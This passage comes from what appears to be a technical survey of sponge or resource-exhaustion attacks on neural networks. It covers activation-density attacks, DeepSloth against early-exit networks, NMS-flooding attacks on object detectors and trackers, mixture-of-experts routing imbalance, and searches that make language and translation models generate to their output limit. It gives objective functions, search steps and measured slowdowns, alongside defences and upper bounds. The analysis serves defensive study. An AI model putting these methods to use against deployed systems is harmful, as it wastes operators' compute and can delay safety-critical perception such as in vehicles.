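Energy also rises only slightly with density on this simulated chip. On ResNet-18, the share of zeros after ReLU fell from 40 to 32 percent, but energy rose by 3 percent. Memory traffic is probably the reason, since the chip has to fetch the weights however many activations are zero.

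On real hardware the effect was hard to detect. Shumailov and colleagues ran about 30,000 images through a processor until its temperature settled, then measured natural, random and crafted images in shuffled order. MobileNetV2 used 1.5 percent more energy on the crafted ones. They needed about 100 measurements of each kind to establish the difference statistically. GPU readings had a standard deviation of more than 15 percent, too much for a comparison.

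The same appendix gives an energy increase of more than 7 percent for MobileNetV2 on the simulated chip, although the table shows 2.9 percent. The larger figure is probably relative to random noise, since processing the crafted images took 8.3 percent more energy than processing noise.

### A design that gains more from zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues found much larger effects when they simulated Cnvlutin, a 2016 accelerator design whose running time depends strongly on the number of non-zero activations. With changes too small for a person to notice, their images increased running time by a factor of 1.12 to 1.43 across four classifiers, averaging 1.19. When the changes were allowed to be noticeable, the factors were 1.37 to 1.59, averaging 1.48.

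Their example of a self-driving car shows how the slowdown follows from density. On average, 45 to 50 percent of the activations in VGG16, an older image classifier, are zero, so the density at the midpoint is 0.525. The attack divides the share of zeros by 1.79, which raises the density to 0.735. If running time is proportional to density, it should rise by a factor of 0.735/0.525, or 1.4, which matches the simulation. In the roughly 600 milliseconds that the car has to notice an obstacle, the chip would process 21 frames instead of 30. Under the same assumption, the largest possible factor is 1/0.525, or about 1.9, when no activations are zero.

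Most of the gap between these results and the 3 percent for ResNet-18 seems to come from how much the simulated hardware gains from zeros, rather than from the search. Shumailov and colleagues reduced the share of zeros on that network by a factor of 1.28, close to the average of 1.25 that Krithivasan and colleagues achieved with their small changes. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups attacked different networks, and one reports energy while the other reports time.

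A third simulation supports this explanation. On SparCE, a general-purpose processor with extensions for skipping zeros, the attack raised running time by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.14. Such a processor spends part of its time on loop counters and other instructions that it must execute whether or not the data contains zeros. Even on Cnvlutin, an attack can't slow down the first layer, because ordinary colour photographs contain almost no zeros and the layer gains nothing from zero-skipping. That layer accounted for 26 percent of the running time in one of the four classifiers.

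Krithivasan and colleagues also tried an obvious countermeasure, setting small activations back to zero. It weakened the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6 to 8 percent, even when they accepted a 5 percent loss of accuracy on normal images.

### Flat images as cheap sponge examples

Random noise lowers an image classifier's energy use, whereas random strings were a crude but effective way to raise a language model's. In a simulation by Shumailov and colleagues, noise used about 4 percent less energy than natural photographs on ResNet-18 because it left more activations at zero. This also hampered their genetic algorithm, whose random changes kept pushing images that used more energy back towards noise. Changing only 1 percent of the pixels at a time gave better results, but the search still raised energy on ResNet-18 by just 0.1 percent.

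Müller and Quiring found that both the crafted images and the densest photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, contain large areas of a single colour. The explanation involves three operations that most image classifiers perform in sequence.

The first is convolution, which slides a small pattern of weights across the picture and produces a large positive or negative number where the picture matches or opposes the pattern. A flat area has no pattern, so the results cluster near zero. The second is batch normalisation, which rescales each result x using fixed numbers from training:

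y = γ(x − m)/√(v + ε) + β

In this formula, m and v are the average and variance seen in training, γ and β are values the network learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The third operation, ReLU, keeps y only if y is positive. When γ is positive, y is positive if x exceeds the threshold m − β√(v + ε)/γ.

Müller and Quiring calculated these thresholds for the early layers of common classifiers and found that more were negative than positive. If a threshold is −0.1, a flat image might produce results between −0.05 and 0.05, none of which become zero, while a detailed image might produce results spread from −2 to 2, nearly half of which become zero.

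An attacker therefore doesn't need a long search. Müller and Quiring filled images with grey, varying each pixel by a barely visible random amount so that no two were identical. On ResNet-18, these images reached a density of 0.710, compared with 0.592 for natural images, 0.668 for the genetic search and 0.672 for the gradient search. They beat both searches on three of the seven classifiers and came close on most of the others. The searches took 23 to 136 minutes per image, while the grey images took practically no time.

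Müller and Quiring also searched the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and picked the 100 that produced the densest activations. On most classifiers, these photographs produced activations nearly as dense as the crafted images did, and they did not look suspicious. An attacker can choose such photographs using one model and use them against another, since images that produce dense activations in one classifier tend to do so in others. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest zeros on ResNet-18.

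The attack is easy to carry out, but that doesn't make it more powerful. Müller and Quiring measured density rather than energy. If energy rises with density at the rate in the original simulation, a density of 0.710 on ResNet-18 would mean about 4 percent more energy than natural images use. They see little room to strengthen the attack, because an image's influence fades in the deeper layers and the first layer's many filters respond to different things, so no single image can activate all of them.

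They also reimplemented both searches from the original image experiments. Their densities differed from the published values by an average of 0.038 for the genetic search and 0.023 for the gradient search, which they regard as small. But their genetic search raised density on ResNet-18 by 0.076, compared with only 0.003 in the original, a noticeably stronger effect.

According to Gu and colleagues' survey, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, could not reproduce the original image results and reported an energy increase of at most about 3 percent on the classifiers tested. That limit is close to the 2 to 4 percent in the table above, so the disagreement is about whether image sponges have a very small effect or a negligible one, at least on hardware like the simulated chip.

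### Spiking networks

In spiking neural networks, by contrast, the amount of computation depends mostly on how active the neurons are. Each artificial neuron has an internal charge that rises when signals arrive and leaks away between them. When the charge crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a signal that carries no magnitude, to every neuron it connects to. Each delivery counts as one synaptic operation. On chips designed for these networks, a neuron that doesn't spike causes no synaptic operations and uses almost no energy.

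In 2022, Krithivasan and colleagues attacked spiking networks with ordinary photographs converted into spikes, and raised the number of spikes by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, extended the attack to the kind of data these networks are meant for, using inputs from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, and from a simulated inner ear. The attacker has white-box access and can add or delete individual events. The search favors inputs that push every neuron to fire at every time step and that produce more spikes for the class the network originally predicted.

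| Task | Synaptic operations, crafted per input | Estimated energy | Synaptic operations, one fixed mask | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50× | 3.40 → 5.06 mJ | 1.19× | 3.40 → 4.04 mJ |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 0.059 → 0.093 mJ | 1.24× | 0.059 → 0.073 mJ |
| Hand gestures | 2.60× | 8.98 → 22.22 mJ | 1.09× | 8.98 → 9.79 mJ |

The individually crafted inputs changed at most about 1 percent of the possible events, and the predicted class stayed the same in at least 98 percent of cases. But crafting one gesture input took about four minutes on an Nvidia A100, and the gesture lasts 1.45 seconds, so an attacker could not craft inputs this way for a live camera feed.

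For that situation, Raptis and Stratigopoulos prepared a single mask in about a minute and applied it to every input. They suggest that an attacker could produce such a mask with a fixed light in the camera's view or with tampered sensor software, though they built neither. The mask needs no further computation, but it has a weaker effect and is easier to notice. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points.

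Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use by multiplying the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published value for Intel's Loihi-1 chip. This leaves out static power and the energy for updating each neuron's charge. Both would add to energy use with or without the attack, so the attack would probably increase the whole chip's energy use by a smaller factor than it increases synaptic operations.

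The absolute amounts are also small. On a device that recognises one gesture per second around the clock, the mask would add about 25.5 kilojoules (7 watt-hours) over a year, which is less than one full phone charge. That could matter for a sensor that has to run for years on a tiny battery, but would hardly matter for a device that is plugged in.

### Density in language models

The Transformer, the design behind most language models, originally used ReLU in part of each layer, and a few current models still use it or a variant. Many others use smooth functions such as GELU, which RoBERTa uses, or SiLU, which the Llama models use. For an input of −2, ReLU gives exactly 0, GELU about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24. A chip can skip the exact zero without changing the result, but not the other two values. A system could treat small values as zero to save work, but the quality of the text might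 suffer.

A density attack therefore has almost no savings to remove from a language model that uses smooth activation functions and runs on ordinary GPU code. None of the representative attacks that Gu and colleagues list in their 2026 survey works mainly by raising activation density in a text generator. Their list is a selection, so someone may have demonstrated such an attack.

Density could matter more in a language model that used ReLU and ran on software that skipped the weights of inactive units, because much of decode time is spent reading weights. Suppose two thirds of the model's weights belong to ReLU units, and an ordinary token activates 10 percent of those units. The system then reads the other third of the weights plus a tenth of the two thirds, or 40 percent. An input that activated every unit would increase the amount read per token by a factor of at most 2.5.

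That calculation applies to one request at a time, as on a personal device. A shared service that handles 16 requests in the same step has to read a unit's weights if any of the requests activates it. If each request activates an unrelated 10 percent of the units, together they need about 81 percent, and the system reads 88 percent of all weights even without an attack. An attacker could then increase the amount of weights read by at most about 14 percent.

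## Input-adaptive networks and object detectors: work that depends on the input

An ordinary image classifier runs every layer on every picture, so an attacker can do little to increase its computation. In many other systems, the amount of work depends on what the input contains. An input-adaptive network skips some computation when an input looks easy, and an attacker can craft inputs that make it skip less. An object detector runs its whole network on every picture but then passes a list of possible objects to a later stage, and an attacker can give that stage more work by making the list longer.

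An attack on a network that skips computation can at most make it run in full. In an object-detection system, the maximum computation in a later stage depends on how many objects the system lets into that stage and how steeply the computation grows with their number.

### Stopping early and skipping layers

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its layers. It handles a picture as follows:

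1. It runs the layers up to the first exit.
2. The exit assigns a probability to each class. The highest of these probabilities is the exit's confidence.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the network returns the most probable class and stops.
4. Otherwise it runs the layers up to the next exit and repeats the test. The last exit always gives an answer.

With a threshold of 0.9, a clear photograph of a truck might leave at the first exit with a confidence of 0.96. A photograph of a half-hidden cat might score 0.5 at the first exit and 0.7 at the second, then leave at the third with 0.92. Some networks test entropy instead of confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

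The designer has to set the thresholds low enough to save computation, but not so low that the network stops on too many wrong answers. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) used held-out images to choose thresholds that saved as much computation as possible while losing at most 5 percent of the network's accuracy, or 15 percent in a second setting.

Other input-adaptive networks always run to the end but skip some layers. SkipNet, for example, has gates that each calculate a number from the current values. If the number is below a threshold, the network skips the next group of layers and passes the values on unchanged.

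Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, made what they believe was the first attack on the energy use of input-adaptive networks. They used the network's internal values as a proxy for the energy an input would use, and searched for small changes to a picture that made the network skip less computation. In the best case, the attack restored all the operations the network had saved.

Restoring all the savings does not mean doubling the work. If a network normally saves a share s of its operations and an attack restores a share r of those savings, the work rises by a factor of

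(1 − s + r × s) / (1 − s)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − s). Pan, Zheng and colleagues, in *GradAuto*, report both shares for several networks, and the factors in this table follow from them.

| Network | Operations normally saved | Factor with ILFO | Factor with GradAuto | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| SkipNet, trained to skip more | 30% | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
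| ManiDP, which skips parts of layers | 49% | 1.82 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

GradAuto does better because it avoids two problems that Pan and colleagues found in the earlier search. The calculated changes jumped abruptly whenever a gate opened, and a change that opened one gate often closed another. GradAuto limits the size of each step and removes the part that would close open gates. But even a perfect attack on the first network in the table adds only 18 percent, because that network saved so little before the attack.

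Gu and colleagues mention a far larger figure for EREBA, a black-box attack on adaptive networks that raised energy use by up to 2,000 percent, to 21 times the normal amount. Since an attack can't make the network do more than its full work, an increase that large is possible only if the network normally does less than 5 percent of that work on the input. The figure is a maximum, so it may come from an image that normally needs exceptionally little computation, or from a baseline that leaves out the energy the device uses anyway.

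### DeepSloth: keeping every exit unsure

Hong and colleagues attacked early-exit networks with a method they call DeepSloth. They first tried existing adversarial attacks and found that these often made the networks faster, because a network stops at an early exit when its prediction there is confident, even if the prediction is wrong.

DeepSloth therefore tries to make every exit unsure. It searches for a change v to the picture x that minimises

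Σ L(F_i(x + v), u)

where F_i is the list of probabilities at exit i, u is a list that gives every class the same probability, and L measures how far apart the two lists are. With ten classes, the attack pushes every probability towards 0.1, which is the lowest confidence an exit can have. No pixel may change by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To measure the effect, Hong and colleagues plot the share of pictures that have left the network against the share of its full computation used so far, and take the area under the curve. The score ranges from 0 for a network that never stops early to nearly 1 for one that always stops almost immediately. It is roughly the average share of computation that the exits save, so subtracting it from 1 gives the average share used. The table shows this average for their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet,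 a harder set with more classes.

| Network and pictures | Normal work, share of full | Work under attack | Factor | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 85% → 17% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 87% → 12% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 4.3 | 88% → 13% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 55% → 7% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 57% → 6% |
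| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 57% → 2% |

The attack makes every network do nearly its maximum computation, so the factor by which computation increases depends almost entirely on how much the network normally saves. MSDNet, which was designed for early exits, has the largest increase on easy images because it normally stops after about a ninth of its full computation.

DeepSloth also ruins accuracy, so an operator who checks answers would notice it. Hong and colleagues avoided this by making the target list u slightly favour the correct class. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, this version kept accuracy at 81 percent and removed nearly all of the savings.

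### When the later layers are in the cloud

In another test, Hong and colleagues split MSDNet at its first exit, with the small first part on a device and the rest on a cloud server. The device sends a picture to the cloud only if the first exit is not confident enough. The delay comes from the network round trip, which takes about 11 milliseconds.

| Pictures | Sent to the cloud, normal → attacked | Average delay, normal → attacked | Factor |
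|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% → 96% | 0.5 → about 11 ms | 22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% → 99.97% | 7.4 → about 11 ms | 1.5 |

Each delay is roughly 11 milliseconds times the share of pictures sent. Under attack, both sets reach the same maximum delay of one round trip per picture. The factor of 22 is high because the device normally handled nearly all the CIFAR-10 pictures by itself.

These averages appear to exclude computing time on the device and the server. If computing took another 5 milliseconds per picture in every case, the attack would raise the CIFAR-10 delay from 5.5 to 16 milliseconds, a factor of 2.9 instead of 22.

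The paper's abstract gives another range, 1.5 to 5 times. Gu and colleagues point out that this is the ratio of the added delay to the time the attacker spends, about 2 milliseconds of GPU time per picture, not to the normal delay. Few other papers report this measure of how much the attacker gains for the effort.

### Reusable changes, transfer and retraining

DeepSloth is most effective when the attacker has the model's parameters and prepares each picture separately. Hong and colleagues also made universal changes, which an attacker calculates once and adds to any picture. These raised the average work from about 23 to 38 percent of the full network on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, but only from 11 to 15 percent on MSDNet.

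Attacks transferred better from MSDNet to VGG-16 than in the other direction. Pictures prepared on MSDNet raised VGG-16's average work from about 23 to 37 percent, while pictures prepared on VGG-16 raised MSDNet's only from 11 to 13 percent. The attacker did not need the victim's training data, since a VGG-16 trained on a different set of pictures gave the same 37 percent.

An obvious defence is adversarial training, which includes attacked pictures in the training data. When Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ordinary adversarial examples, the work under DeepSloth fell from 99 to about 67 percent of the full network's work. But the work on normal pictures rose from 23 to between 39 and 47 percent, and accuracy on them fell from 89 to 72 percent. The operator would thus lose much of the benefit of early exits on normal pictures to limit the damage from an occasional attack. Training on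 DeepSloth pictures instead kept the work on normal pictures at about 26 percent and cut the work under DeepSloth to 56 percent, but accuracy was again 72 percent and the network remained weak against ordinary adversarial examples.

### Vision transformers that drop parts of the picture

Vision transformers cut a picture into small squares and treat each one as a token, much as a language model treats pieces of words. Some save work by dropping tokens that seem unimportant, such as squares of empty sky. The DeSparsify attack makes small changes to a picture so that the model keeps every token. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack raised the number of operations by 44 to 100 percent without changing the model's answer.

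SlowFormer has the same aim but uses a visible patch that works on any image and covers as little as 2 percent of it. Neither attack can make the transformer do more computation than it would with no tokens dropped, so an increase of 100 percent is possible only in a model that normally saves at least half of its operations.

Some adaptive networks have no full version to set an upper limit on their work. A neural ODE calculates its answer by following a curve in steps, taking smaller steps where the curve bends sharply. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called AntiNODE produced inputs that took 335 percent longer to process than normal ones by forcing more steps. The limit is whatever minimum step size or maximum number of steps the programmer has set, much like a language model's output limit.

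### Why extra boxes slow an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names the object. For a given picture size, detectors in the widely used YOLO family produce a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. Most candidates contain only background. Others are duplicates around the same object, because training usually matches many predictions to each object (*Can't Slow me Down*, 2024).

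A program called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide it into four tasks:

1. Discard candidates with low confidence.
2. Sort the others by confidence.
3. Calculate how much pairs of boxes overlap, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
4. Keep the most confident box, remove the boxes that overlap it too much, and go on to the next box that remains.

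Suppose three boxes surround a car and one surrounds a pedestrian. NMS compares the best car box with the other three boxes and removes the two duplicates. Only the pedestrian box is left, so no further comparisons are needed. If none of the four boxes overlapped, NMS would need three comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, or six in all. For n boxes that do not overlap, it needs n(n−1)/2 comparisons, the same number as for the overloaded hash table. A hundred boxes need 4,950 comparisons, and 20,000 need about 200 million.

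The attacker therefore wants many confident boxes that hardly overlap. Gu and colleagues say the computation grows roughly quadratically with the number of boxes. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) calls the worst case factorial, but this must be a mistake. The process it describes removes one box per round, so the comparisons in successive rounds add up instead of multiplying.

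### Phantom Sponges and Overload

Shapira and colleagues first tried to slow YOLO by raising its activation density, as in the original sponge attack. This failed because most of its activations are already nonzero for ordinary pictures. They then targeted NMS, searching for a single pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of a video. They optimized the pattern to raise as many candidates as possible above the confidence threshold, shrink the boxes so that they overlap less, and keep the boxes of the real objects where they were.

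They prepared the pattern on 1,500 driving images and tested it on another 500. It increased total processing time by 45 percent, and the detector still found 77 percent of the original objects. In a separate video test, the speed fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second, or from 25 to about 62 milliseconds per frame. Random patterns did not slow the detector and even reduced the time spent on NMS.

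Slowing the detector further meant losing more real objects. When Shapira and colleagues stopped trying to preserve them, about 19,200 candidates reached NMS, but the detector found only 18 percent of the original objects. With a compromise setting, 13,800 candidates reached NMS and the detector found 56 percent of the original objects. With this setting, the pattern created phantom objects mostly at the sides of the picture, where fewer real ones appear.

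The delay grows far less than the number of comparisons. Gu and colleagues describe a similar attack, Groundswell, that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible comparisons rose by a factor of about 36,000, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7. A GPU makes many comparisons at once, and most of the normal time is spent running the network itself, which the attack leaves unchanged.

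The hardware matters for the same reason. *Overload* (2023), the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, notes that NMS takes negligible time on the high-end GPUs that researchers normally use, but significant time on edge devices, the small computers in cameras, robots and vehicles. Chen and colleagues attacked detectors on such devices and, according to Gu and colleagues, made them take up to 10 times as long to process a single picture.

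### SlowTrack and objects that persist

In a self-driving car, the boxes that NMS keeps go to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where each known object will be, matches these predictions with the new boxes and starts a new track for each unmatched box. With M tracks and N boxes, it normally compares M × N pairs to choose the best matches.

A phantom object can cause work in more than one frame because the tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while in case the object was only hidden. Meanwhile, new phantoms arrive. If an attack adds 100 unmatched boxes per frame and the tracker waits 30 frames before deleting a track, the tracker may end up holding 3,000 false tracks. Limiting the number of boxes per frame slows this growth but does not prevent it.

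The SlowTrack attack exploits this build-up. Gu and colleagues report that it slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera system by 28.4. The whole system slowed much less because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. In a driving simulator, about 95 percent of the attacked runs ended in a crash, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks.

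A later measurement of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, gives a smaller factor and shows that the added time is spent on tracking. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds, a factor of 43. It also reduced the tracking accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08. An operator monitoring accuracy would therefore notice the attack, but perhaps too late to protect a moving car.

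Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, produce one box per object and do not need NMS. This protects the detector but not the tracker that receives its boxes, which *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks. Gu and colleagues report that the detector's own time stayed within 1 percent of normal. With changes too small to notice easily, the total time rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 with one common tracker, and the system still finished every frame within 33 milliseconds. Changes four times as strong raised the total time by a factor of up to 13.54 with another tracker and made the system miss every deadline.

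### The EVADE re-evaluation

Monteuuis and colleagues tested whether attacks on NMS would work in real products. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, they present an evaluation framework called EVADE and conclude that such attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy". According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered four attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms.

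The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model a car or camera used. The universal patterns also failed on pictures from a different collection, even when both collections showed road traffic. But converting a model to another file format did not stop the attacks. Converting it to 8-bit numbers, a common way to fit models onto small devices, did not stop Overload either.

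The detector limits how much delay an attack can cause, because it caps the number of candidate boxes passed to NMS at about 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so YOLOv8's worst case is about a tenth of YOLOv5's. Monteuuis and colleagues measured NMS time for different numbers of boxes on each platform and compared the results with time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed these limits. On a CPU, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8.

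Much of this agrees with the original results. The 62 milliseconds per frame in the Phantom Sponges video test is also below 100 milliseconds. Whether it does any harm depends on the time budget. A system that must process 30 frames per second has only 33 milliseconds for each, so at 62 milliseconds it would have to drop about half of them. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds likewise exceeds the paper's own 30-millisecond budget but is far below the budgets in EVADE.

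In EVADE, Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and inferred what the attacks could do, instead of timing every attack on every platform. Their tests covered only the YOLO family, and they left out DetStorm, which projects patterns onto real scenes, because its code is not public. SlowTrack was not among the four attacks either, so the results provide little evidence about delays in a tracker.

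Their evidence on defences is even weaker. They measured how many boxes NMS output, but not how many it received or how long it took. One of their recommended settings keeps only the 10 most confident boxes instead of 300. The program applies this emission cap after NMS has finished its comparisons, so it shortens the list for the tracker but doesn't reduce the work NMS does.

The findings nevertheless suggest that a remote attack on an unknown detector is unlikely, at least with the published methods. The risk is greater for an older detector that runs NMS on a slow processor, if the attacker can obtain the same model.

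### Early exits in language models

Developers have added early exits to BERT, a 2018 language model that reads and classifies text. The exits work as they do in an image classifier. An attack called SAME defeats them by changing the text, and Gu and colleagues report that it slows BERT and three related models, including RoBERTa, by up to a factor of 5. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list SAME as a white-box attack.

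Again, the attack can at most force the model to run in full. If texts leave a 12-layer BERT after 2.4 layers on average, forcing every text through all 12 slows it down by a factor of 5. If they normally leave after the sixth layer, the slowdown is at most a factor of 2.

Gu and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary attacks that aimed only for wrong answers also slowed BERT down, whereas similar attacks often made Hong and colleagues' image classifiers faster. The study attributes BERT's slowdown to confidence that rises and falls from layer to layer. Changing pixels often makes an image classifier confident in a wrong answer, but BERT may alternate between two answers when words are changed.

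These models run once per text. In a model that generates text, early exits can save work on every token. An attack on them would multiply the work per token by at most a similar factor and would not by itself make the answer longer.

### Why uneven routing delays a group of devices

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which skip computation in another way. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each such layer and uses two per token.

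The number of experts per token is normally fixed, so an attacker can't make this kind of model activate all of them, but may influence which ones the router picks. Operators often spread the experts over several devices because the whole model is too large for one. The devices exchange results after each layer, and the next layer can't start until every token has the results from both of its experts, so all the devices wait for the busiest one.

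Suppose eight devices hold one expert each, and 1,000 tokens arrive together. Each token needs two experts, which makes 2,000 pieces of work, or 250 per device if the router spreads them evenly. If the router sends every token to the same two experts, two devices have 1,000 pieces each and the other six have none. This part of the layer then takes up to four times as long, although the total number of calculations hasn't changed. The idle devices still draw static power.

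| Tokens from the attacker | Work on the busiest device | Factor for this part of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 325 | 1.3 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 625 | 2.5 |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

The figures in the table apply when the router spreads everyone else's tokens evenly. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the tokens makes this part of the layer take 30 percent longer, and everyone whose tokens are in the same group has to wait. The percentage increase for the whole response is smaller, because attention and communication between devices also take time.

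Uneven routing probably matters most in prefill, when thousands of tokens pass through a layer at once. In decode, reading the weights takes most of the time, so a few extra tokens for the same expert add little delay.

Gu and colleagues report that Misrouter, an attack that needs only queries, increased delay by a factor of 2 to 4 by disturbing the routing. That range matches the example, but the maximum slowdown depends on how the experts are distributed across devices. If each device holds several experts and the ones the router chooses most often share a device, that device could end up with all the work. This part of the layer could then slow down by a factor as large as the number of devices.

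## Output length: delaying the point at which a model stops

The number of forward passes a language model runs depends mainly on when it selects the end-of-sequence token. The designer fixes the amount of work in each pass and the user chooses the length of the prompt, but neither directly chooses the number of passes. Most ordinary answers end long before the output limit. The attacks in this section delay the end-of-sequence token so that generation continues towards that limit.

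### What a longer output costs

Let a be the cost of one decode pass apart from attention, and b the cost of attending to one earlier token. After a prompt of P tokens, the pass for the i-th output token has to deal with a history of about P + i tokens, so it costs a + b(P + i). Adding up the passes for N output tokens gives roughly

cost = aN + b(PN + N²/2)

The first part is linear in N. In the second part, PN comes from attending to the prompt at every step, and N²/2 comes from attending to earlier output tokens, since an output token has on average about N/2 others before it. Prefill happens once, and the computation it takes depends only on P.

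If we measure a and b in data read, as the formula by Niu and colleagues does, a is the request's share of the weights and b is the size of one cache entry. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If 64 requests share each decode step, a is 12.7 gigabytes and b is about 0.0005 gigabytes. The table shows the totals for one request with a 100-token prompt.

| Output tokens | Weights read | Cache read | Total | Factor in tokens | Factor in data read |
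|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.24 TB | 0.03 TB | 3.27 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 51.8 TB | 4.4 TB | 56.2 TB | 16 | 17.2 |
| 32,768 | 414.7 TB | 270.1 TB | 684.8 TB | 128 | 209 |

Up to a few thousand tokens, the amount of data read is almost proportional to the length of the output. At 32,768 tokens, the cache accounts for two fifths of the data read. Once the history passes about 25,000 tokens, the machine reads more from the cache than from the weights for each new token. If the same request ran alone, the machine would read all 810 gigabytes of weights for every token, and the last factor would be 129 instead of 209. The squared term therefore matters most on a busy server that handles very long texts.

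### The output limit as a ceiling

No attack can produce more tokens than the output limit allows. The amplification factor in tokens is therefore at most

output limit ÷ ordinary output length

If ordinary answers average 256 tokens, an attack can make an answer at most 16 times as long as the average under a limit of 4,096 tokens, and at most 4 times as long under a limit of 1,024. This bound also holds for future attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the input.

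The ceiling is higher for services whose ordinary answers are shorter. The squared term can make the ceiling on computation slightly higher than the ceiling on tokens, as with the 17.2 in the table.

### One letter in a translation

*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face. Of these, 1,400 had a limit on output length in their configuration files, and 1,370 had one between 500 and 600 tokens. None had a limit on running time, which would depend on the hardware.

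Eight of the ten most popular models had an output limit of 512 tokens, but real translations are much shorter. In a large collection of United Nations documents, the median English translation from French had 24 tokens and the longest had 97. For Chinese into Russian, the median was 42 and the maximum 180. The limit is about 21 times the first median and 12 times the second.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the same data that a low limit is impractical, because a limit of 42 would cut off half of the Russian translations. That is a good argument against 42, but a limit of 200 would have been enough for every translation in the five language pairs they list.

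Their attack starts from a real sentence and changes one to three of its tokens. It is a white-box search that tries to lower this quantity:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ [p_i(end) + p_i(o_i)]

Here x is the input sentence, n the number of output tokens, p_i(end) the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step i, and o_i the token that the model currently selects at that step. Lowering the first probability delays the end. Lowering the second pushes the model away from its present translation, which would otherwise lead to a natural end. The search works as follows:

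1. It calculates how strongly each input token influences f and picks the most influential one.
2. It generates variants of that token by inserting a character, substituting another token, or substituting a word that fits the same grammatical structure.
3. It translates every variant of the sentence and keeps the one with the longest output.

In one example, inserting a single letter into a German word raised the translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23. Searching for one such change took about 17 seconds on average. Four older methods that look for inputs that cause wrong translations raised the number of decode steps by at most 20 percent, so wrong translations aren't usually long.

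*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to nine models and added a black-box search. This search deletes each input token in turn, measures the change in output length, and then tries replacements for the token whose deletion changed the length most. The table shows the average factor by which the output token count rose on the six translation models when the searches replaced whole tokens. The factors are calculated from the published percentages.

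| Model | Output limit | One token, white-box | Three tokens, white-box | One token, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 512 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 26.6 |
| MarianMT | 512 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| U-DL | 200 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| T5 | 200 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| FairSeq | 200 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

On T5 and U-DL, replacing three tokens gave the same increase as replacing two, to two decimal places, probably because nearly all the translations had already reached the 200-token limit with two replacements. If so, T5's ordinary translations averaged about 47 tokens, and no search could have raised that average by a factor of more than 4.3.

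The limit does not explain the low factors for FairSeq and AllenAI. It could do so only if their ordinary translations averaged more than 110 tokens, which is very long for a sentence. The searches probably failed to find inputs that keep these models generating. Two models with the same limit can therefore differ a lot in how easily an attacker can reach it.

The black-box attacker did about as well as the white-box one. It can count the tokens in each reply, so the search has an exact measure of success and doesn't have to rely on noisy response times.

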